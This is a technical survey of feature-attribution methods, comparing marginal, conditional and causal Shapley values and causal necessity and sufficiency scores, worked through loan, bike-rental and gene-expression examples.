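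Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP, the best-known method of this kind, in 2017. They defined it with the conditional average but approximated that with the marginal average, assuming that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with the marginal average.

Their argument rests on the distinction between an object's real features and the numbers that an algorithm receives. Each number normally copies its own real feature, and no number affects another. Setting the inputs in S by hand therefore leaves the dropped inputs with their usual joint distribution, and averaging the output over it gives the marginal value function:

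E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

This is back-door adjustment with the dropped inputs as the adjustment set. The only causal knowledge it needs is that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any program.

Janzing and colleagues show what goes wrong otherwise with f = x₁, where x₂ is always equal to x₁ and both are 1 half the time. The function ignores x₂. With conditional averaging, the values are:

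- v(∅) = ½
- v({1}) = x₁
- v({2}) = x₂ = x₁, because observing x₂ reveals x₁
- v({1, 2}) = x₁

The Shapley value of x₂ is then ½(x₁ − ½) + ½(x₁ − x₁) = x₁/2 − 1/4. Although f never uses x₂, x₂ gets a credit of ¼ when x₁ = 1 and −¼ when x₁ = 0, the same as x₁. With marginal averaging, v({2}) stays at ½ because setting x₂ has no effect on x₁, so x₂ gets a credit of 0 and x₁ gets all of x₁ − ½. The conditional result is consistent with Shapley's rule that an input that never changes v gets nothing, because revealing x₂ changes v even though f doesn't depend on x₂.

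Janzing and colleagues also answer an objection to marginal averaging. Let f = x₁ + x₂, with independent inputs that equal 2 with probabilities p and q and equal 1 otherwise. At (2, 2), the credits are 1 − p and 1 − q, which differ when p ≠ q, although f is symmetric and the two values are equal. They reply that the value further from its mean accounts for more of the output's deviation from its mean. This seems right, since the credits divide that deviation between the inputs.

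Their numerical evidence is weaker than their argument. They used linear functions, for which they took the correct credit to be αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), where αⱼ is the weight of feature j. In simulated Gaussian data and in 10,299 records from smartphone motion sensors, marginal Shapley values came closer to this standard than conditional ones. But the standard is the marginal Shapley value of a linear function, so the comparison could reveal estimation error but not which definition is better.

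### Season, temperature and bike rental

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes et al. (2020) accept that marginal averaging explains the algorithm, but they want an explanation that includes causal relations in the world. Their main example is a model that predicts bike rentals from season and temperature. If the model relies on temperature alone, marginal Shapley values give identical explanations for its predictions on a 13 °C autumn day and a 13 °C winter day, even though season affects temperature and 13 °C is cool for autumn but warm for winter.

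Let x₁ be the season and x₂ the temperature, both measured from their means, and let the model be f = βx₂. The mean temperature for a given season is αx₁. With α = 0.5, β = 2, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the prediction is 6. Revealing the season first raises the expected temperature from 0 to 1 and the expected prediction from 0 to 2. Revealing the temperature then adds the remaining 4. If we intervene on the temperature first, it contributes all 6, and the season adds nothing because the temperature no longer depends on it. Averaging the two orders gives attributions of 1 for the season and 5 for the temperature.

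In 2019, Christopher Frye, Ilya Feige and Colin Rowat proposed *asymmetric Shapley values*, which use only the orders that put causes before their effects. This leaves only the first order, so the season gets 2 and the temperature gets 4. Frye and colleagues combined this restriction with conditional averaging, but it also works with causal averaging.

Heskes and colleagues compare four causal graphs that produce the same data. In the chain, x₁ causes x₂, as season causes temperature. In the fork, x₂ causes x₁, as when a model predicts hotel occupancy from the season, x₂, and ignores the temperature, x₁. In the other two graphs, obesity and sleep apnoea either share a hidden cause or affect each other. Their formulas give these credits to (x₁, x₂):

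| Causal graph | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric conditional | Causal | Asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, x₁ → x₂ | (0, 6) | (1, 5) | (2, 4) | (1, 5) | (2, 4) |
| Fork, x₂ → x₁ | (0, 6) | (1, 5) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
| Hidden common cause | (0, 6) | (1, 5) | (1, 5) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
| Mutual influence | (0, 6) | (1, 5) | (1, 5) | (1, 5) | (1, 5) |

Each contribution has a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in expected output from fixing a feature at its value while the distribution of the features not yet revealed stays the same. The indirect part is the further change in expected output when fixing the feature changes that distribution.

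| Credits | x₁ direct | x₁ indirect | x₂ direct | x₂ indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 6) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| (1, 5) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| (2, 4) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The direct effect of x₁ is always zero because the model does not use it. Marginal Shapley values can contain only direct effects, so they are always zero for a feature that affects the output only through other features.

The conditional column is the same for all four graphs. Rozenfeld explains this by showing that the conditional credits, (1, 5), are the average of the asymmetric credits for the chain, (2, 4), and for the fork, (0, 6). Conditional averaging therefore amounts to assuming that x₁ causes x₂ in one order and that x₂ causes x₁ in the other. He concludes that it wrongly treats correlation as causation and that nobody should use it for correlated features. His argument is convincing if the credits are supposed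 to be causal, but it doesn't apply to someone who only wants to know how informative each feature is about the output, since that involves no causal claim.

Heskes and colleagues have the analyst sort the features into groups, put the groups in causal order, and state for each group whether its features correlate because of a hidden common cause or because they affect each other. The method does not require a full causal graph. If all the features form one group, the causal Shapley values equal the marginal ones when the features share a hidden common cause, and the conditional ones when the features affect each other. An analyst who computes either version and interprets it as an effect in the world implicitly makes the corresponding assumption.

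They tested the method on bike-sharing data from Washington, D.C., for 2011 and 2012, using an ensemble of decision trees instead of a neural network. On 10 October 2012 the temperature was 13 °C and the model predicted 6,117 rentals. On 3 December it was 13.27 °C and the model predicted 6,241. Marginal Shapley values attributed both predictions mainly to temperature, in nearly the same way. Asymmetric values attributed them mostly to the season, and symmetric causal values attributed them to both season and temperature.

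There is no correct answer to check these explanations against. Heskes and colleagues prefer theirs because, according to psychological research, people explain an event by contrasting it with what would have been normal. They recommend a user study but didn't do one. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods for high-stakes decisions, analysts gave their highest clarity rating to a variant that draws each dropped feature independently of all the others. This result doesn't support the idea that including causal structure makes explanations feel more natural to people, although a clear explanation can still be wrong.

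Asymmetric values are also unstable. Consider the function g from earlier, which equals 1 when two binary inputs differ. If the inputs are independent and each is 1 half the time, the mean of g is ½, and knowing one input leaves it at ½. When g = 1, the input that comes second gets the remaining ½, so each input gets ¼ averaged over the two orders. If the analyst adds an arrow from x₁ to x₂ with zero strength, the data do not change, but x₁ must come first, so x₁'s credit falls to 0 and x₂'s rises to ½.

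### Inputs that never occur

Marginal averaging keeps the known features of one example and fills in the dropped features from another, and the combination may be impossible. Rozenfeld's example is a person under 16 with a driving licence. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider a model whose third feature is always the product of the first two. If x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, then x₃ must be 6, but computing v({1, 2}) requires running the model on inputs such as (2, 3, −1). The model was never trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary, yet they affect the explanation of an ordinary example.

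Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland had made a similar complaint in 2019, arguing that marginal values can give incorrect explanations when features are highly correlated. They proposed drawing the dropped features from an estimate of their conditional distribution, using a Gaussian model, a related model called a copula, or a weighted average of similar examples. Frye and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct data, for the same purpose.

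The functions 3x₁ + x₂, 4x₁ and x₁ + 3x₂ all give the same score as one another for any real applicant if x₁ and x₂ always agree. At (1, 1), their marginal credits are (1.5, 0.5), (2, 0) and (0.5, 1.5), while their conditional credits are all (1, 1). Janzing and colleagues could argue that these are different functions and that an explanation should distinguish them. Kumar and colleagues could answer that the functions differ only for applicants who don't exist. Both are right, and the choice between marginal and conditional credits depends on whether the question is about the function itself or its behaviour on real applicants.

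Developers can also exploit this problem deliberately. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues (2020), who built models that discriminate illegally on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones that SHAP generates, so the explanations make the models look fair. Rozenfeld attributes the weaknesses of marginal averaging to practical problems, namely sparse data or poor extrapolation, and thinks analysts can often fix them at least partly. An auditor can't rely on such fixes when the developer is dishonest.

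Causal averaging can also run the model on unrealistic combinations of features. In the bike example, intervening on the temperature doesn't change the distribution of the season, so the analyst runs the model on July temperatures in January. If the features correlate only through a hidden cause, causal and marginal averaging use the same inputs. Asymmetric values avoid such combinations in the chain, because the season always comes before the temperature, but they have the instability described above.

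Conditional averaging stays within the data but has its own problems. Kumar and colleagues point out that an exact calculation for d features needs 2ᵈ different distributions, which the analyst has to estimate separately from the model being explained. The credits also depend on which features the analyst includes. Suppose f = ab, where a and b are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At (1, 1), both get a credit of 0.375. If the analyst adds a feature c that always equals b, the predictions stay the same, but the credit to a rises to 0.417, while b and c get 0.167 each, or 0.333 together. Asymmetric values avoid this change if the analyst knows that b causes c, because c then gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues regard this dependence on prior causal knowledge as a serious limitation.

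### Loans and genes

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional averaging depends on the goal. They recommend marginal values for understanding a particular model and conditional values for learning about the world through a model. They tested the claim in two experiments with linear models.

In the first, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their population means and recorded the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

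This result follows from the design, because in a linear model the marginal Shapley value of a feature is its weight times its distance from the mean, which is also how much the log odds change when someone moves the feature to its mean. No other ranking could have lowered the log odds faster. The experiment does confirm that conditional values can direct an applicant to features the model ignores. But Chen and colleagues motivate the experiment with applicants who want to know what they would have to change to get a loan, and applicants can change only their real features, not the model's inputs. An explanation based on marginal averaging leaves out whatever a degree adds to the score by raising income.

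The second experiment used measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. Chen and colleagues chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response by adding up their activity levels and some Gaussian noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. Down to every position, the ranking by conditional values included more of the 40 chosen genes than the ranking by marginal values, and both rankings did better than a random ordering.

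The Lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and give the others no weight. Conditional averaging shares that gene's credit with the rest of the group, including true genes that the Lasso dropped. This compensates for the model's omission but doesn't measure what any gene does. Chen and colleagues got a similar benefit by fitting an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated features. They found more true genes with its marginal values than with the Lasso's. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation with 1,000 samples took six hours on a laptop.

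Chen and colleagues also trained a linear model to predict death within five years, using health survey data on 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index (BMI). Marginal values gave BMI no credit, whereas conditional values gave it some and gave the other features less. The researchers suggest that conditional values could expose a model that excludes a sensitive feature but relies on a proxy for it, though they concede that an ordinary analysis of correlations could do the same.

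### When the outcome belongs to the world

The drug response in the gene experiment was an outcome in the world, as opposed to the output of a model. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, define *do-Shapley values* for such outcomes. The formula is the same as for causal Shapley values, but with the real outcome Y in place of the model's output:

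v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

Their example is a video-streaming company that wants to know how much sales calls, discounts, reported bugs and six other factors contribute to keeping its customers. They prove that do-Shapley values are the only measure that meets four requirements: the contributions add up to the whole effect, a variable with no causal influence contributes nothing, variables with equal causal influence contribute equally, and the contributions of any group of variables approximate the effect of setting them together.

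The distinction between Y and f(X) matters when a feature helps predict an outcome without affecting it. Suppose a test result t equals a disease's severity y plus a disturbance c, so the model t − c recovers y exactly. Neither t nor c affects the disease, so both have a do-Shapley value of zero. The causal Shapley value of c for the model's output is −½(c − E[c]), which isn't zero because the model subtracts c. *cc-Shapley* (2026) found a negative value of this kind in a similar simulation and calls it false. It is false as a statement about the disease, but the model does use c.

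The company cannot set a customer's variables to new values and observe the outcome, as it could with a function's inputs, so it has to identify the effects from its records. Nine variables have 2⁹ = 512 subsets, each with its own interventional average. Jung and colleagues give a condition under which the data and the causal graph determine all of these averages. The condition is that no variable is linked to a variable it directly causes by a hidden common cause, or by a chain of variables in which each adjacent pair shares one. It fails, for example, if education raises seniority at work and unrecorded ambition raises both.

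This condition is sufficient, but Jung and colleagues do not show that it is necessary. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) state in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that all the subsets are identifiable if and only if the effect of intervening on each variable alone is identifiable. This reduces the company's 512 checks to nine. They also save computation by grouping subsets with the same effect. In the bike example, fixing the season cannot change the number of rentals once the temperature is fixed, so one calculation covers both the temperature alone and the temperature with the season. The number of distinct cases for d variables lies between d and 2ᵈ, depending on the graph.

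Identified effects must still be estimated, and each subset may need a different formula and different fitted models. In *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) instead train one structural causal model to reproduce the distribution of the data, then use it to simulate every intervention. In their salary example, an intervention on education changes seniority but not age. Conditional averaging would also change age, even though education doesn't affect it, and marginal averaging would change neither. The method requires a known causal graph. It also requires positivity, so it can't handle two features that always agree.

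Dominik Janzing and Patrick Blöbaum co-wrote both the 2019 argument for marginal averaging and the do-Shapley paper. The two positions are consistent because the 2019 argument concerned only the inputs of an algorithm. Jung and colleagues note that marginal and do-Shapley values coincide for a model's output if the features do not affect one another. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues later measured what each variable in a real causal graph adds beyond what it inherits from its causes, in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2024).

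### The dispute in 2026

Marginal averaging is now the default in much of the software. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used Shapley method for decision trees, use it unless the analyst chooses otherwise. The paper also repeats the objection that marginal averaging exaggerates the importance of correlated features, and it develops statistical inference for the conditional version. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that the choice of value function is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley analysis. They want researchers to report it with their results because they think no attribution method is free of assumptions.

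Work on the causal version has moved from crediting the variables in a graph to crediting the arrows between them. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) assigns credit to each arrow and defines a feature's credit as the sum over its outgoing arrows. In a model that predicts salaries, education's credit would then be split between the model's direct use of it and its effect through seniority. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) also attributes outputs along causal paths and tests such methods on simulated graphs with up to 1,000 features. The true effects are known in these simulations, unlike in the bike data, but so is the causal graph, which analysts rarely know in full.

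Even the notation is still ambiguous. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) uses E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] for the marginal average, while *Null importance* (2026) uses the same expression to define causal Shapley values. For the loan applicant with a degree and a high income, the degree's credit is 1.5 if X stands for the model's inputs, but 1.7 if X stands for the applicant's real features and a degree raises income.

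## Necessity and sufficiency scores for a credit decision

Shapley values divide a score among an applicant's features, but a lender usually uses the score to approve or reject the application. A graduate who got a loan may ask whether they would have been rejected without the degree, which is a question about necessity. A rejected applicant without a degree may ask whether having one would have got them approved, which is a question about sufficiency. A feature can have a high necessity score and a low sufficiency score, or the reverse.

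### Three probabilities of causation

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013; first published in 2000) defines three quantities for a binary cause X and a binary outcome Y. As before, Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes a case would have with and without the cause.

- Probability of necessity: PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)
- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P(Y₁ = 1, Y₀ = 0)

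Among cases that had both the cause and the outcome, PN is the share that would have lost the outcome without the cause. Among cases that had neither, PS is the share that would have gained the outcome with the cause. PNS is the share of all cases in which the outcome would occur with the cause but not without it.

The table gives these quantities for four functions of two binary inputs. The inputs are independent, each equals 1 with probability 0.5, and the cause is x₁ = 1.

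| Function | Output is 1 when | ATE | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | at least one input is 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AND | both inputs are 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| XOR | the inputs differ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₂ only | x₂ is 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Take OR. Among inputs with x₁ = 1, the output is always 1, and half of them also have x₂ = 1. Those would keep their output without x₁, so PN is 0.5. An input with x₁ = 0 and output 0 must have x₂ = 0, and setting x₁ to 1 always raises its output to 1, so PS is 1. The output follows x₁ whenever x₂ = 0, so PNS is 0.5. The three are linked by a formula that Tian and Pearl give:

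PNS = P(X = 1, Y = 1) · PN + P(X = 0, Y = 0) · PS

For OR, this is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5.

A lender using the OR rule approves anyone with a degree or a high income, while a lender using the AND rule requires both. The ATE of a degree is 0.5 under either rule. Only half of the approved graduates would be rejected without their degrees under OR, compared with all of them under AND. A degree would get every rejected non-graduate approved under OR, but only half of them under AND.

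The ATE equals PNS minus P(Y₁ = 0, Y₀ = 1), the share of cases in which the cause prevents the outcome. For XOR, both terms are 0.5, so the ATE is zero. It is also zero for a function that doesn't depend on x₁. The ATE therefore can't distinguish an input that changes the output in every case from one that never does.

### What data can settle

We could fill in the table because we know the functions. A medical trial measures only how common the outcome is with and without the treatment. For XOR and for "x₂ only", the output is 1 half the time whichever value x₁ has, so a perfect trial of x₁ would give the same results for both, even though PN is 1 for XOR and 0 for "x₂ only".

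Tian and Pearl worked out how much the data do say. The joint distribution of X, Y₁ and Y₀ consists of eight unknown probabilities. Trial results and observed frequencies each fix certain sums of them, and linear programming then finds the largest and smallest values of PN, PS and PNS that fit. If nothing confounds X and Y, with p₁ for the frequency of the outcome when X = 1 and p₀ for its frequency when X = 0, the result is:

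max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

Dividing both limits on PNS by p₁ gives the bounds on PN, and dividing them by 1 − p₀ gives the bounds on PS. Suppose 60% of people exposed to a chemical fall ill, compared with 20% of unexposed people. Then PNS lies between 0.4 and 0.6, PN between 0.67 and 1, and PS between 0.5 and 0.75. We can't narrow these ranges using the same data without another assumption.

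Courts have often held a defendant responsible only if exposure more than doubled the risk. Doubling guarantees a probability of necessity (PN) of at least 0.5, but PN can also exceed 0.5 when the risk rises by less. Tian and Pearl therefore consider the rule a conservative version of the "more probable than not" standard.

The assumption that closes the gap is *monotonicity*, which means that the cause never prevents the outcome. With monotonicity and no confounding, all three quantities equal their lower bounds, so PN in the chemical example is 0.67. If there is confounding, PN also requires the frequency of the outcome under intervention:

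PN = [P(Y = 1) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0))] / P(X = 1, Y = 1)

The numerator is how much the probability of the outcome would fall if nobody had the cause. Removing the cause changes nothing for people who never had it, and under monotonicity it can't create new cases, so the whole drop comes from people whose outcome depended on the cause.

Data can refute monotonicity but can't establish it. Monotonicity means that the cause never prevents the outcome, so giving the cause to everyone can't make the outcome rarer than it is now, and taking it from everyone can't make it more common. XOR's output is 1 half the time whether x₁ is left alone, set to 1 or set to 0, so it passes this test even though x₁ prevents the outcome in half of the cases.

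### Running the model twice

An analyst who can rerun the network can compute PN and PS directly instead of bounding them. The PN of a degree is the share of approved graduates whose decision flips when the analyst changes the degree input to 0 and reruns the network. PS is the share of rejected non-graduates whose decision flips when the input is changed to 1. Monotonicity is unnecessary because the second run supplies the potential outcome that a trial can't observe. The analyst still has to choose a reference distribution and, for a feature with more than two values, an alternative value to compare with. As in marginal averaging, the second run may use a combination of features that no real applicant has.

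The PN of a degree depends heavily on the choice of distribution. If the OR lender's applicants resemble those in the earlier loan example, where degree and income agree 90% of the time, then 90% of the approved graduates also have a high income and would keep their loans without the degree. The PN of a degree therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

An analyst who has only the lender's records might instead compare approval rates, which are 100% for graduates and 10% for other applicants. With these rates, the formula for unconfounded data gives a PN of (1 − 0.1)/1 = 0.9. But 55% of applicants get a loan now and 50% would if nobody had a degree, so the formula for confounded data gives the correct PN of (0.55 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.1.

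This assumes that family background explains the correlation. If a degree raises income instead, only 10% of the approved graduates would have had a high income without their degrees, so the PN of getting a degree is 0.9. The PN of the network's degree input is still 0.1, and the 0.9 figure depends on a causal model of applicants.

### LEWIS and the causal graph of applicants

Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, built a system for questions of this kind and named it LEWIS after the philosopher David Lewis. Its necessity and sufficiency scores are PN and PS for a chosen group of applicants, k, which can be everyone, a subgroup such as women, or people who match one individual. The analyst supplies a causal graph of the features but not the functions behind the arrows. LEWIS then estimates the scores from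 records of the algorithm's inputs and decisions. For a higher value x and a lower value x′ of a feature:

necessity = [Σ_c P(reject | c, x′, k) · P(c | x, k) − P(reject | x, k)] / P(approve | x, k)

Here c runs over the values of a set of features that, together with those defining k, meets the back-door condition. If family background explains the correlation in the loan example, that set contains income, and the formula gives 0.1. If a degree raises income, the set is empty and the formula gives 0.9. The records are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the graph.

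The formula needs monotonicity. On XOR it gives x₁ a necessity of 0, although PN is 1. Galhotra and colleagues tested milder violations on synthetic data by making the effect of age non-monotonic. They measured the violation as the share of approved applicants with the lower value who would be rejected if they had the higher value. This share is 1 for XOR. The estimated scores stayed within 5% of the true ones as long as the share was below 0.25. They expect neural networks to be among the models that violate monotonicity, but the share is usually unknown for a real model.

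The main credit example uses the German credit dataset, which contains 1,000 bank customers with 20 attributes and labels them as good or bad risks. The algorithm was a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees. In one illustration, for a rejected applicant, the stated purpose of the loan had a sufficiency of 28%, meaning the algorithm would have approved the loan with 28% probability if the purpose had been furniture. For an approved applicant, credit history had a necessity of 53%.

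Over the whole population, credit history and checking account balance had nearly perfect sufficiency scores, while every attribute had a low necessity score. Galhotra and colleagues explain that several attributes count in favour of an applicant, so losing one rarely overturns an approval. The OR row in the table shows the same pattern. Raising the account balance from below zero to above 200 Deutschmarks was more likely to reverse a rejection for older applicants, which the researchers attribute to their typically better credit histories.

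Nobody knows the true scores, so the researchers judged these results by whether they agreed with intuition and earlier studies. LEWIS computes a score for each pair of values of an attribute and reports the largest, so a nearly perfect sufficiency score for account balance describes the most effective change to the balance, not a typical one. An attribute with many values also has more pairs, which makes a high score more likely.

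Galhotra and colleagues tested LEWIS on a synthetic version of the dataset, with 10,000 records and known functions, so that they could compare its scores with the true ones. LEWIS's average scores were close to the true values. SHAP gave age and sex scores near zero because they affected the credit score only through account balance and savings. An analysis of the algorithm's direct use of its inputs should produce these near-zero scores, although Galhotra and colleagues count them against SHAP.

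The LEWIS paper applies its method to a neural network on only one dataset, which covers about 48,000 people and is used to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The network's predictions differed from those of two tree-based models on more than 20% of test cases. The network relied most on an attribute called "class". LEWIS also ranked country and sex highly because the causal graph contained arrows from them to class, so those ranks are wrong if the arrows are wrong.

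LEWIS can also suggest what a rejected applicant should change. It searches for the set of changes that requires the least effort and has a sufficiency above a chosen threshold. For 1,000 rejected synthetic applicants and a threshold of 0.9, every suggestion met the threshold with the least possible effort.

### LENS and the converse definitions

The same names have another meaning in Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*. Their method, LENS, scores a condition c on the input, such as "x₁ = 1", for an output y:

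- PS = P(f = y | c), the share of inputs meeting the condition that get the output
- PN = P(c | f = y), the share of inputs with the output that meet the condition

For OR, three of the four equally likely inputs produce an output of 1, and two of those three have x₁ = 1, so the LENS value of PN is 2/3. The causal value is 1/2.

| Function | Causal PN | LENS PN | Causal PS | LENS PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
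| OR | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| XOR | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Watson and colleagues based their choice of definitions on logic, where "x is sufficient for y" means that x implies y. "x is necessary for y" can mean either that y implies x or that the absence of x implies the absence of y. The two readings of necessity are logically equivalent, but they are not equivalent when probabilities replace implications. For OR, P(x₁ = 1 | f = 1) is 2/3, whereas P(f = 0 | x₁ = 0) is 1/2.

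The causal definitions of PN and PS describe only what would happen to the outcome if the cause changed. The LENS definitions also cover how many of the outcomes a cause accounts for. Applying them to the condition and the output, and then to their negations, produces four different measures, while the causal definitions give two. Watson and colleagues compare their PS and PN to the precision and recall of a classifier that predicts the output from the condition.

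A measure like recall is useful when a decision can be reached in several ways, because it shows what share of approvals a list of explanations covers. But it doesn't measure necessity in the sense the graduate had in mind. If every applicant is over 18, "over 18" has a LENS PN of 1 even if the model ignores age. With the distribution in the table, LENS also gives x₁ the same scores for XOR as for the function that never uses x₁.

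The framework lets the analyst avoid this by choosing another distribution. Suppose they keep only inputs with x₁ = 0 and an output of 0, then set x₁ to 1. P(f = 1 | c) is now 1 for XOR and 0 for "x₂ only", which are the causal values of PS. Watson and colleagues prove that their measures can reproduce both causal quantities this way, with the causal PN measuring how sufficient removing the cause is for getting the opposite outcome. They also object to the claim by Galhotra and colleagues that non-causal explanations are incorrect and misleading, since many legitimate uses of "necessary" and "sufficient" are not causal. Their objection is fair as a point about language, but a rejected applicant who asks what to change needs the causal version.

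LENS searches through sets of features, starting with the smallest. It keeps each set whose probability of sufficiency (PS) reaches a threshold and skips any larger set that contains one already kept. It then reports how much of the outcome the kept sets cover together.

Watson and colleagues tested LENS on a version of the German credit data with nine features, using another ensemble of decision trees. For 50 applicants, they compared the features that SHAP ranked highest with the best set of the same size found by LENS. The LENS sets had a higher PS at every size. This result was almost guaranteed because LENS, unlike SHAP, selects sets by their PS.

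They also compared LENS with Anchors, an earlier method that looks for conditions under which a prediction rarely changes. When the required PS was 0.9, Anchors missed it for 14 of 100 applicants and LENS for none. Anchors allows a 10% failure rate by default, so its result is close to what should be expected.

In the more informative causal example, the model had rejected a 23-year-old man with a skilled job, free housing and little in savings. Treating features as independent, LENS proposed changes such as a highly skilled job, a loan of 30 months instead of 45, or being 65 and owning a home. The researchers then fitted a structural causal model to an assumed graph and let each change affect the features downstream. Being 24 was now enough on its own, at a cost of 0.07, whereas every earlier option had a cost of at least 1. The list also included being female, which an applicant cannot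 act on. The threshold in this example was zero, so a change could appear on the list without being likely to work.

### Scores from a search for counterfactuals

Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, wanted to know whether the features that popular methods rank highest are necessary or sufficient for a prediction. They used algorithms that search for *counterfactual examples*, which are altered inputs, as close as possible to the original, that get a different prediction. Their scores depend on how often the search succeeds:

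- necessity = success rate when only the chosen feature may change
- sufficiency = success rate when every feature may change − success rate when the chosen feature must stay the same

An applicant with both a degree and a high income applies to the OR lender. Changing only the degree never flips the decision, so the degree's necessity is 0. Changing both features flips the decision, but changing income alone does not, so the degree's sufficiency is 1. For the AND lender, the degree's necessity is 1 and its sufficiency is 0.

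The researchers took 200 test inputs from each dataset and ranked the features with SHAP and with LIME, which approximates the model near one input by a linear function. They then searched for between one and eight different counterfactuals per input. On the German credit data, none of the top three features had a necessity score above 50%, and many scores were below 30%. The search nearly always succeeded when it could change all of the lower-ranked features instead. Sufficiency was close to zero for each of the top three.

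On data from LendingClub, LIME ranked the grade that the company assigns to each loan as the most important feature for 98% of the inputs, and SHAP did so for 73%. Changing the grade alone was almost always enough to change the model's decision when the researchers asked for one counterfactual, but the grade's necessity fell quickly when they asked for more. Its sufficiency stayed below 20% with DiCE, an algorithm that searches for varied counterfactuals.

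Mothilal and Tan conclude that highly ranked features are often neither necessary nor sufficient. The scores exaggerate this. The comparison on the German data lets the search change 17 features at once instead of one. The grade has seven levels, so changing it alone can produce at most six different counterfactuals. If the search has to find eight, the grade's necessity can't exceed 75%, however strongly the model depends on it. For a feature with two values, necessity can't exceed 12.5%. Scores for a single counterfactual don't have this limit.

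The sufficiency score is also much stricter than PS. PS is the share of rejected applicants who would succeed if one feature changed and the rest stayed the same. The search checks whether any change to the remaining features could overturn the decision, which is nearly always possible with 19 other features. Attributes of the German data can therefore have almost perfect sufficiency according to LEWIS, while the top-ranked features have almost none according to Mothilal and Tan. The models may differ too, but the scores measure different things. A rejected applicant needs the LEWIS score, while someone who wants to know whether a feature guarantees the decision needs the score from the search.

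The searches also produce a ranking, based on how often they change each feature. With DiCE, the number of existing loans and the number of dependants were the two most important features for 98% of the inputs in the German data, while LIME ranked them 13th and 18th. The DiCE ranking arises partly because an algorithm that must return several different counterfactuals eventually has to change minor features.

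A separate case study used a neural network with two hidden layers to predict hospital admission from 222 features. Changing only LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing only its first or second. The third-ranked feature was often the triage nurse's severity rating. The LIME and SHAP rankings had almost no correlation. All of these scores treat features as independent, and Mothilal and Tan leave causal links between features to later work.

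### Causes of a single decision

PN and PS are averages, even when the group is small. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of an *actual cause* that gives a verdict on one case. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, apply Halpern's 2015 version to networks whose input features affect one another. A set of feature values is a cause of a decision if it meets three conditions:

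1. The applicant has those values and received that decision.
2. Changing all of them would change the decision, possibly while the analyst holds some other features at their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The features that the analyst holds in place are the *contingency*. If an applicant to the OR lender has both a degree and a high income, neither feature alone is a cause of the approval, but the pair is. Under the older definition that Mothilal and Tan start from, the analyst may also hold features at values the applicant didn't have. If income is set to low, the decision depends on the degree, so the degree counts as a cause by itself.

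Strobel and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that predicts loan defaults. The applicant has a high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. The network gives a risk of 0.66, and the bank classifies 0.5 or above as high risk. Lower expenses would reduce the risk to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause of the decision. Changing the cashflow alone doesn't change the decision, because in the causal model this applicant would then acquire unsecured exposure. If the analyst changes the cashflow but holds unsecured exposure at its actual value, the decision flips, so negative cashflow is also a cause.

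Better cashflow would, strangely, create unsecured exposure because of how the example represents noise. Negative cashflow without a guarantor normally produces unsecured exposure, but a background variable reverses this rule for exceptional applicants like this one, so the exposure appears when its usual cause disappears. If the background variable only blocked the exposure, changing the cashflow would flip the decision without any contingency. The causal graph would be the same, so a graph alone isn't enough to determine the causes of one decision.

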